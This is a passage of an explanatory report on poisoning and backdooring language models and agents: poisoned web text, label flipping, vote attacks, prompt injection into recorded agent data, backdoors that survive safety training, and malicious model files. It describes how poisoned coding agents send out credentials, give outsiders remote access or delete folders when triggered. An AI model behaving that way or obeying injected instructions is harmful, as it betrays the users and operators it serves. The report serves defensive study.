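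These are the results at the highest rate, as changes from an unpoisoned model of the same size:

| Weights | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining shifted all five models by about the same amount. Instruction tuning removed more of the effect in the larger ones, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. Poison without labels marking question and answer is harder for a filter to spot, but it had no measurable effect on the 1.3-billion-weight model after tuning.

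This is mildly reassuring for people who use finished assistants, but less so for companies that download a model straight after pretraining. However, models with 1.3 billion weights are small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. The poison also had no trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions might correct a general bias towards Boeing but leave in place a backdoor that only a trigger activates.

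The amounts of poisoned text were also large. The 1.3-billion-weight model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate meant about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At around 50 tokens a comment, that is about 10,000 comments, and at the same team's survival rates, an attacker would have to post more than 250,000 for that many to survive. The lowest rate did shift the model's result from 52.5% to 63.7% before tuning, but nobody has shown that 250 comments about aircraft would have an effect.

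### Pages that made it into real datasets

Some website owners who object to AI crawlers run tools that feed them worthless or deliberately false pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of such tools and found 564 distinct documents from three sites in the crawls of January to June 2026. The operators of these sites control what their pages contain, so the first condition always holds for them.

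Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training set, so the team also searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. Two of the 2025 crawls that went into FineWeb had captured 36 pages from one of the sites, a maze of automatically generated nonsense, and one of those pages (2.8%) was in FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar share, 3.0%, when they ran archived pages from the maze through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. One page is very little evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering gives a roughly accurate estimate of how many pages get through.

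The share of text that survives filtering varies widely between pipelines. Zhang and colleagues collected text from a service that generates plausible but false technical writing and ran it through three public filtering pipelines. One kept 0.1% of it, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and the third kept 50.8%. The 5.5% figure for comments also comes from a single pipeline, and the share could be far higher or lower for commercial developers, whose filters are secret.

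For commercial models there is only indirect evidence. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of scam web addresses in language models' output, found 2,029 malicious domains that four models from three companies all produced. The paper attributes this overlap to the companies having collected the same parts of the public web. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the models' output, and nobody traced the domains through the companies' data.

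The NSA and its partners note that web-crawled data, unlike Wikipedia, has no trusted curator who might notice a malicious change. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data to avoid it for now. The router company could follow that advice for its own fine-tuning, but the model it downloaded has already been trained on the web.

### Code, annotators, users and recorded agents

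Developers also take in outsiders' work through narrower channels, mostly after pretraining. Some of these channels are open to fewer people, but each contribution has a larger effect on the model. An outsider's influence depends on which part of a training example they control.

| Route | What the outsider controls | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | Everything in the outsider's own repository | Which repositories to collect, and the filters |
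| Annotators who write answers | The text of the answer | The requests, and any checks on the answers |
| Annotators who compare answers | Which of two answers counts as better | The requests and both answers |
| User feedback | The prompt and the vote | The model that writes the answer, and which votes to train on |
| Recordings of agents from a supplier | Every step in the recording | The choice of supplier, and the filters |
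| Recordings of the developer's own agent | A web page or tool that the agent uses | The agent, the sites it visits and the filters |

#### Public code

Anyone with an account can publish code on GitHub. Zhang and colleagues tested the filters for the training data of StarCoder2, an open family of coding models, on programs from the service that also generates false technical writing. They checked 164 of the programs by hand and found faults in 66.5%, such as broken logic or calls to functions that don't exist. The filters still passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code, because they check whether a file looks like normal source code, not whether it works.

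The test assumes that somebody has uploaded the code to a public repository, which at least one existing tool does automatically. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the faulty code, so they didn't measure how it would affect them.

#### Hired annotators

A dishonest annotator who writes example answers can put almost anything in them, but one who only compares answers has less freedom. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the realistic threat here is an annotator who can change only the label, because the request and both answers are already fixed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) likewise says that flipping labels can't create new comparisons. If none of the router company's comparisons concerned firewalls, an annotator would struggle to teach the assistant anything specific about them.

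Changing labels may still be an efficient attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them, and other work in which flipping a small, carefully chosen subset of labels was enough to steer a model. According to *SAFER* (2025), a study of the models that score answers, earlier researchers did this by flipping 0.3% of the labels. But an attacker probably has to see much of the dataset to choose the most damaging labels, and a hired annotator normally sees only one batch.

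#### User feedback

Users may be able to teach a model false answers by voting on its responses, even though they don't write the responses themselves. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested one method in *LLM Hypnosis*. The user words a request so that the model gives a false answer some of the time, and upvotes the response only when it is false. If the developer trains on the votes, the model may start giving the false answer to people who ask an ordinary question.

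The experiments used simulated feedback and an open model with 7 billion weights, not a live service. In a set of 2,000 examples, 10% came from the attacker. Training raised the share of multiple-choice questions in which the model chose a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to as much as 65%. The attack still had an effect when malicious votes were a smaller share of the data. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no malicious votes.

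But multiple-choice questions show the model the false answer, and real users rarely do that. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model mostly reverted to its earlier knowledge about both the animal and the financial news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of its open answers were false. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of open-ended programming tasks after training with just 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

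The router company would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if it automatically retrained on votes from its thumbs-up button. It could limit the damage by counting only a few votes from each customer, or by having support staff read the popular answers before retraining on them.

#### Recorded agent actions

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as clicking through websites or calling other programs. Developers train agents on recordings of what an agent saw and did at each step. They may buy these recordings, or let a strong model explore the web and train a cheaper model on the resulting recordings.

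Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Malice in Agentland*. A dishonest supplier can write a harmful action directly into a recording. In a test with shopping-support tasks, 100 poisoned samples (2.5% of the data) made the trained agent send private information to an outside server in 97% of tasks where the trigger appeared.

When the developer makes its own recordings, the attacker has no access to the data but can hide an instruction in a web page or tool that the recording agent uses. This is ordinary prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, the recording includes its harmful action, and the next model learns it as an example of good work. In a test of web browsing, other models first labelled the recordings and discarded those that made little sense, but 1,242 poisoned samples remained in a set of about 54,000. The model trained on this set followed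 the hidden instruction in about 92% of tasks, compared with 41% before training. In the shopping-support test, the figure rose from 17% to 100%.

Boisvert and colleagues placed the instructions in test environments, not on the public web. A real attacker would have to control a site that the developer's agent visits during recording, and the developer chooses which sites the agent visits. Even then, the finished agent would do harm only if it encountered the same hidden text again, for example by returning to the attacker's page.

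## What poisoned data can do, and how much of it is needed

Experiments since 2025 suggest that clean training data protects a model against some effects of poisoned data, but much less against backdoors. This weakens developers' earlier reason for not worrying much about a few hundred poisoned documents, which was that large models also train on billions of clean ones.

### Three effects of poisoned data

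The least targeted effect of poisoned data is general degradation, in which the model gets worse at everything. If someone floods the router company's support queue with nonsense tickets and the company trains on them, every customer gets worse answers. The company will probably notice, because ordinary quality tests detect this kind of damage.

Poison can also shift a model's belief or preference, which changes its answers on one subject and little else. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used poisoned text to make language models state that California is larger than Texas. Graf and colleagues' exchanges favouring Boeing over Airbus were the same kind of poison. The changed answers need no trigger, so anyone who asks about the subject, including a tester, may get them.

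A backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears, so the router company could test its assistant on ten thousand ordinary questions and see nothing wrong.

| Effect | Inputs affected | Tests that would reveal it | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | All of them | Ordinary quality tests | Rise in the model's error on clean text |
| Shifted belief or preference | Questions on one subject | Tests that cover the subject | How often the model favours the attacker's answer |
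| Backdoor | Inputs with the trigger | Tests that happen to include the trigger, or something close to it | The three measures below |

The effects can overlap, since an attacker may use a trigger to switch on gibberish or a false belief.

### The three measures of a backdoor

The attack success rate is misleading by itself. If poison makes a model answer every question in German, the model scores 100% on a test for a backdoor that switches its language, but it is simply broken. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore use three measures:

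- Attack success rate is the share of outputs showing the planted behaviour when the trigger is present.
- Clean accuracy is the share of outputs that don't show it when there is no trigger.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of outputs that don't show it when the input contains something similar to the trigger but not the same.

An attacker wants all three to be 100%. In one of the team's fine-tuning runs, with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, the model scored 96%, 100% and 93%. The last figure means 7% of near misses set off the backdoor, so a tester is slightly more likely to find it by accident.

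A backdoor stays hidden only if clean accuracy is very high. If the router company's assistant handles a million ordinary conversations with a clean accuracy of 99.9%, about 1,000 customers will see the planted behaviour, and some of them will complain.

The same measures work for other kinds of model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into speech-recognition models that respond to one person's voice, so the near misses are other people's voices. On two models, the backdoor worked on 90.2% and 97.0% of the target's recordings and was triggered by mistake on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' recordings. But the first model's word error rate on one standard test rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

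### Count against rate in pretraining

Earlier researchers usually described an attack by its poisoning rate. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for instance, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. An attack that needs a fixed share of the data gets harder as datasets grow, because the attacker has to place more documents. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, growth makes the attack easier, because a larger dataset draws on more places where an attacker can put those documents.

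Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be a good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every set-up three times with different random choices, for a total of 72 models.

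The planted behaviour was harmless: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To measure it, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity comes from the loss used in training:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability a model gives each token. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to giving every token a 1% chance, so gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose. The team judged that a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

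With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and so did 500. By the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-weight model the arithmetic is:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

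420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016% of the training data

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model. Under the older assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, an attack on the largest model would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length. The experiment therefore lowered the estimated number of documents needed for this kind of attack by a factor of about 600.

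The same model also learned the backdoor from the same number of documents when it was trained with half or double the amount of clean text. This helps address the possibility that extra clean text does have a diluting effect, but that it was hidden because larger models learn more from each example.

Souly and colleagues then used poisoned data to train a different behaviour, switching from English to German, into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Attacks had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poisoning rate. It also made little difference whether the poison arrived about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

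The arrangement of the poisoned examples did matter in one respect. A training program processes examples in batches and updates the model's weights once per batch. When the team packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so putting several poisoned examples in one batch partly wastes them. An attacker on the open web would rarely have this problem, because a few hundred documents among millions will almost never land in the same batch.

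### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that normally refuses harmful requests. The poisoned examples taught it to comply when the trigger was present. Across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. The team got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate of a language-switching backdoor in that model above 80%, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

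The required number isn't perfectly constant. For the Llama results, the team fitted a formula in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and only about four more in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn against relying on the formula far outside the range they tested, because others would fit the results about as well.

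Training settings can affect how much poisoned data an attack needs more than the size of the dataset does. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a sixteenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of fine-tuning, and poison placed at the very end of such a schedule had little effect on Llama.

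A hundred bad tickets could therefore be as dangerous to the router company in a set of 100,000 as in a set of 1,000, provided they all teach the same behaviour and share a trigger.

### How far the 250-document result goes

The figure of 250 is specific to the experiment. The team tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the true threshold for this behaviour lies somewhere between 100 and 250. Document length may matter too. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain only 3% as much text as the experiment's 250 documents.

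Nobody has run the experiment on a model with more than 13 billion weights. These runs also used only 10 to 40 tokens of data per weight, which is low by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining mix holds well over 100 tokens for each weight of the larger model. A constant number of documents might still be enough for bigger models or higher ratios of data to weights, but the evidence doesn't cover those cases.

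Gibberish is also about the easiest behaviour to plant, because the model only has to learn to stop making its normal predictions after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The team pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, turned them into agents that run commands on a computer, and tested whether a trigger made the agents run a command of the attacker's choice. They first planted 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment and slightly more text in total. The trigger worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts at a prompt was enough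 to count. With 200 times as much poison, or 0.1% of the data, it worked on 20%.

These figures don't contradict the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the rate. Hu and colleagues used only one dataset size, so the number and the rate changed together and their effects can't be separated. The experiment does show that 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold for backdoors. The low-rate figures also come from single training runs, and one of them, 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, is lower than the result with a twentieth as much poison, probably because of noise.

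### General degradation and the poisoning rate

The old intuition about dilution holds up better for general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was poisoned. They then measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power of the poisoning rate ε:

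Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training, though both change as training goes on and as models get larger.

Halder and colleagues measured values of a that were not whole numbers, which was surprising because they also prove that smooth models of training generally give a = 2. To see why, suppose training has brought a model to the lowest point of its loss on clean data. A small share ε of poison moves the weights away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum of a smooth loss function, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage should grow as ε², and halving the poison should cut the damage to a quarter.

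Their explanation relies on rare features of the data. They analyse a much simpler learning problem, in which each example concerns one of many separate features and a few examples carry extreme values. A number q describes how rare the extremes are, with a small q meaning that they are common. The learner limits how much any one example can count, and the theory assumes that it uses the best limit. The exponent then depends on how much clean data there is for each feature:

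- With only a few clean examples per feature, a = q ÷ (q + 2).
- With plenty of clean examples for every feature, a = 2 − 2 ÷ q.

For q = 2 these give 0.5 and 1. When clean examples are plentiful, they dilute the poison on every feature, and halving the poison halves the damage. When they are scarce, a single poisoned example can outweigh all the clean ones for its feature. The poisoning rate then determines how many features are affected, each of them badly, and halving the poison reduces the damage by only about 30%.

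The formulas are exact for this simple problem. Applying them to language models requires further assumptions that Halder and colleagues have not established, and they say very low poisoning rates need more experiments. They used higher poisoning rates than most research on attacks and did not test for backdoors.

Backdoors can require a constant number of poisoned documents while degradation follows a power law in the poisoning rate, because the two effects concern different inputs. On ordinary text, clean and poisoned documents push the same predictions in opposite directions during training, so their proportions matter. A rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean documents, so training on them barely changes what the model does after the trigger. In the theory's terms, the trigger resembles a feature with no clean examples. If degradation followed a power law with an exponent of 1 even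 at very low poisoning rates, cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.00016% would reduce degradation about 600-fold, but a gibberish backdoor could still work.

By the same reasoning, shifted beliefs should fall in between. Clean data contains plenty of accurate text about the sizes of Texas and California, which would counteract the poison, but it may contain hardly any about an obscure subject. The router company's products are probably closer to the obscure case.

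### Outnumbering poison with clean data

In their 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners advise developers to add more training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. One method they suggest is augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing examples. They say the method works only when there are few poisoned samples, and only during training, not on a finished model.

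The advice makes sense for general degradation, because adding clean data lowers the poisoning rate, but it does not fit the results for backdoors. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned documents were few, only a few hundred among hundreds of millions, yet extra clean data made almost no difference. Clean data helped when it came after the poison. Continued pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. The agencies' second condition therefore seems too pessimistic, since a developer can also train a finished model further.

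But a developer who doesn't know where the poison is can't choose to put the clean data after it. In Pythia, continued clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by accident for a time, because it quickly restored near-trigger accuracy while the backdoor itself faded slowly.

#### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even make things worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe poisoned examples that did nothing by themselves but produced a backdoor once the team mixed them with clean ones. The main experiment used an open model with 8 billion weights and went as follows:

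1. The team told the model to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that such data can still pass a trait to another model that starts from the same weights.
2. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists. It never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name.
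3. They fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written without the instruction about German for requests with other names or none. This copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name, and to none of the others.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps had no effect, so longer training wasn't the cause. Adding more poisoned lists didn't make up for the lack of clean ones either. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were German.

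Clarke and colleagues explain the result as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned data, every example is a list of numbers and every request contains the name. Training can connect German with either the name or the task of writing number lists, and connecting it with the task takes a smaller change to the model. Ordinary questions don't involve writing number lists, so the German never appears. The clean lists involve the same task without any leaning towards German, which leaves the name as the only thing training can connect with German.

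They turn this into a simple formula for the share L of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones (it is unrelated to Halder and colleagues' q). The constants a and c describe how much training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

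As clean data increases without limit, the last term disappears and L approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, while their share of the training data hardly does. However, the formula doesn't explain why another model, with 4 billion weights, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones.

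The experiments confirm that the type of clean data matters. Replacing all the clean number lists with general questions and answers reduced the share of German answers to zero. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The effect weakened again when the poisoned examples were so diluted that the average batch held less than one.

The effect also appeared in other settings, though not always as strongly. In one, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks when instructed to. Adding clean examples raised the share of broadly harmful or hostile answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. In an image classifier, adding clean images of digits raised a trigger's success on kinds of digits the attacker had not poisoned from 9.8% to 60.5%. The trigger already worked on the poisoned kinds without the clean images.

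Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small language models and poison they had designed themselves. In nearly all the runs they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they did not test pretraining. In other research they cite, clean data weakened an attack. In one study, poisoned comparisons had to make up about 5% of the preference data to create a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests. So clean data can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and a developer who hasn't found the poison can't predict which will happen.

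Data augmentation deserves particular caution because it produces clean examples that closely resemble the rest of the dataset. Examples like these strengthened backdoors in the experiments, although none of the experiments tested augmentation itself. Testing a suspicious batch of data separately can also miss a backdoor. The router company could fine-tune a test model on a contractor's tickets alone, see nothing unusual, and still get a backdoor after mixing those tickets with its own.

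### Whether backdoors survive later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive every later stage, including safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors, including one that made the model write insecure code. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them better than other methods, particularly in smaller models.

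Unlike Hubinger and colleagues' work, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* planted its backdoors in pretraining, poisoning 0.1% of the data, and then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. In a 7-billion-weight model, three of the four attacks still worked, making the model produce gibberish, repeat the user's prompt or state a false belief. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had a visible effect but produced incoherent answers.

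Souly and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they simulated safety training for their language-switching backdoors. They fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia about 2,000 cut it to almost zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to rely on general safety training, which may not oppose it.

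The newest test of poisoned pretraining is Hu and colleagues' experiment with agents. They trained models of three sizes from scratch with 0.1% poison, then applied supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. They compared two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that the victim's own requests may contain, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input. The figures show the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts:

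| Weights | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These numbers are higher than ordinary attack success rates because they allow 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The real averages are probably higher, since some prompts are easier than others. Even a low rate per attempt may be enough for an attacker, because a working agent can meet the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success.

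Further training on clean data did not weaken this backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary-text trigger, the figure was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been low right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of the problem. The poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks.

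The result depended heavily on how the team wrote the poisoned documents. A different style lowered the 92.7% to 3.2%. The finding that larger models are more vulnerable also rests on three fairly small models, and Hu and colleagues say they don't have the budget to confirm it at the scale of leading systems.

A backdoor can also arrive in a model that somebody else has tampered with, as it would for the router company. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three coding models and then trained them as an unsuspecting developer would. Before this training, the trigger made each model try to send private credentials to an outsider in all 100 test cases. Supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks reduced this to 8 cases for the model with 3 billion weights, 20 for the 7-billion model and 7 for the 30-billion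 model. Reinforcement learning left the numbers almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8. Boisvert and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning had little effect on backdoors in agents.

One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning scores only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears in training, the model never tries the harmful action, so the scoring can't penalise it. Unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment, size didn't predict how well the backdoor survived in these models, since the one with 7 billion weights kept more of its backdoor than the one with 30 billion.

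Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor, as it did when Krčo and colleagues retrained their voice-activated speech models on clean recordings. The router company can't count on the same result. A few hours of training on clean tickets would probably weaken a backdoor in the model it downloaded, but if 20% of the effect remained, as in the 7-billion-weight coding model, the attacker would still get the intended response in one out of five triggered conversations.

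## Downloaded models, their files and their learned behaviour

The open-weight model that the router company downloads is a folder of files, which can do harm in two ways. A file may contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it. The weights may also hold harmful learned behaviour, such as a backdoor, which has no effect until the model runs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that such behaviour involves no malicious code.

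Code in a model file usually runs with the permissions of the person who loads it, so on the router company's training server it could copy every support ticket. Learned behaviour can cause harm only through the model's outputs. In a plain chat window it can mislead customers, but in an agent that runs commands it can do nearly as much damage as malware.

### Code that runs on loading

Serialisation means saving the objects in a program's memory to a file so that another program can load them later. For years, most people who shared models in the programming language Python used a serialisation format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, such as creating a table, filling it with numbers and naming it. Some objects need special handling, so one kind of instruction calls a Python function by name, and the format itself doesn't restrict which function.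 An attacker can add a call to a harmful function, which the loader runs while unpacking the weights. The model may still work perfectly afterwards.

Formats that hold only weights remove this possibility. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file starts with a short index listing each table of weights, its dimensions and its position in the file, and the rest is plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides.

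It also recommends loading older files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights. This is weaker protection, because the file can still contain instructions and the loader has to reject the dangerous ones. In April 2025 the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, disclosed that its restricted mode could still run an attacker's code in versions 2.5.1 and earlier.

A downloaded model can be dangerous even if its weight file is safe, because attackers can also put code in an installation script or in the program that prepares the model's inputs. Some models with unusual designs come with their own Python code, which loading programs normally run only if the user has chosen to trust it. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, lists a 2026 flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Versions 0.10.1 to 0.13.9 loaded this code without checking the user's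 choice, so loading a malicious model could run the attacker's code even if its weights were in a safe format.

#### How common malicious files are

Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous files, partly with software from outside companies. One of these companies, Protect AI, reported in April 2025 that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one repository in 27.

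These figures are more than a year and a half old and don't count confirmed attacks. An old file that calls an unusual function for an innocent reason can look suspicious to a scanner. Protect AI also sells scanning software, so it benefits when the problem looks large. JFrog, another security company, looked for harmful code on Hugging Face in early 2024 and found it in only about 100 models.

Scanners also miss some malicious files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which such files still reached popular sharing sites unflagged. A company that limits itself to weight-only formats depends much less on the scanner, though it still has to check any scripts in the model's folder.

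#### Malware hidden among the weights

An attacker can also hide malware in a model's weights. Computers often store each weight as 32 binary digits, and the last few barely affect its value, like the last decimal places of a long number. An attacker can replace those digits with data from another file, and the model will work almost as before. Replacing just one digit per weight in a model with 8 billion weights could hide a file of up to one gigabyte. In *EvilModel* (2021), Wang, Liu and Cui hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

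The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that antivirus programs may not check weights for such fragments. But the hidden malware can't run by itself, because the computer treats it as numbers and multiplies them. Another program has to collect and reassemble the pieces, then run the result. A pickle file can carry that program along with the weights, but a weight-only file can't. With a weight-only file, the attacker therefore needs another way to run code on the machine, and the model only hides and delivers the malware. Storing the weights at lower precision would probably destroy the hidden malware, since it discards the digits that matter least.

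### Poisoned coding agents

Safe file formats don't protect against learned behaviour, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The post came from Microsoft, and the team that works on Defender, a security product the company sells, helped write it.

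*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints. The assumed attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it with an attractive description and then has no further control over it. The experiment used two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, both small enough to run on ordinary office hardware.

The clean training data was about 2,400 recordings of a larger Qwen model solving programming tasks correctly. The team added poisoned recordings, in which the agent encountered a trigger in the result of a routine step and then ran a harmful command. Each poisoned recording had a clean counterpart without the trigger. The team built separate backdoors to delete the user's working folder, send the user's commands to an outsider, and give an outsider remote access to the machine.

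They then tested the models on five public software projects that were not in the training data. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful command ran and had its intended effect. Success rates for the different models and backdoors ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% with about 600 poisoned recordings, and from 84.1% to 94.8% with about 1,200. The models almost never ran the command without the trigger.

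The attack needed far more than the 250 poisoned documents used in the gibberish experiment. With about 240 poisoned recordings or fewer, it never worked on the unfamiliar projects, though it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. Syros and colleagues kept the amount of clean data the same, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned recordings from that of their share of the data. Either way, an attacker who controls the whole training set can include as many poisoned recordings as the attack needs. Someone who only publishes a poisoned dataset has a harder job, because the victim may mix it with other data.

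#### The effect on ordinary performance

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at their normal work, so the team added a short round of reinforcement learning on harmless tasks. The scores below are averages on two standard tests, one of command-line tasks and one of repairs to real Python projects. The attack success rates are for the backdoor that leaks the user's commands.

| Weights | Measure | Original model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
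|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Terminal tasks | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| | Software repairs | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| | Attack success rate | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion | Terminal tasks | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| | Software repairs | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| | Attack success rate | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

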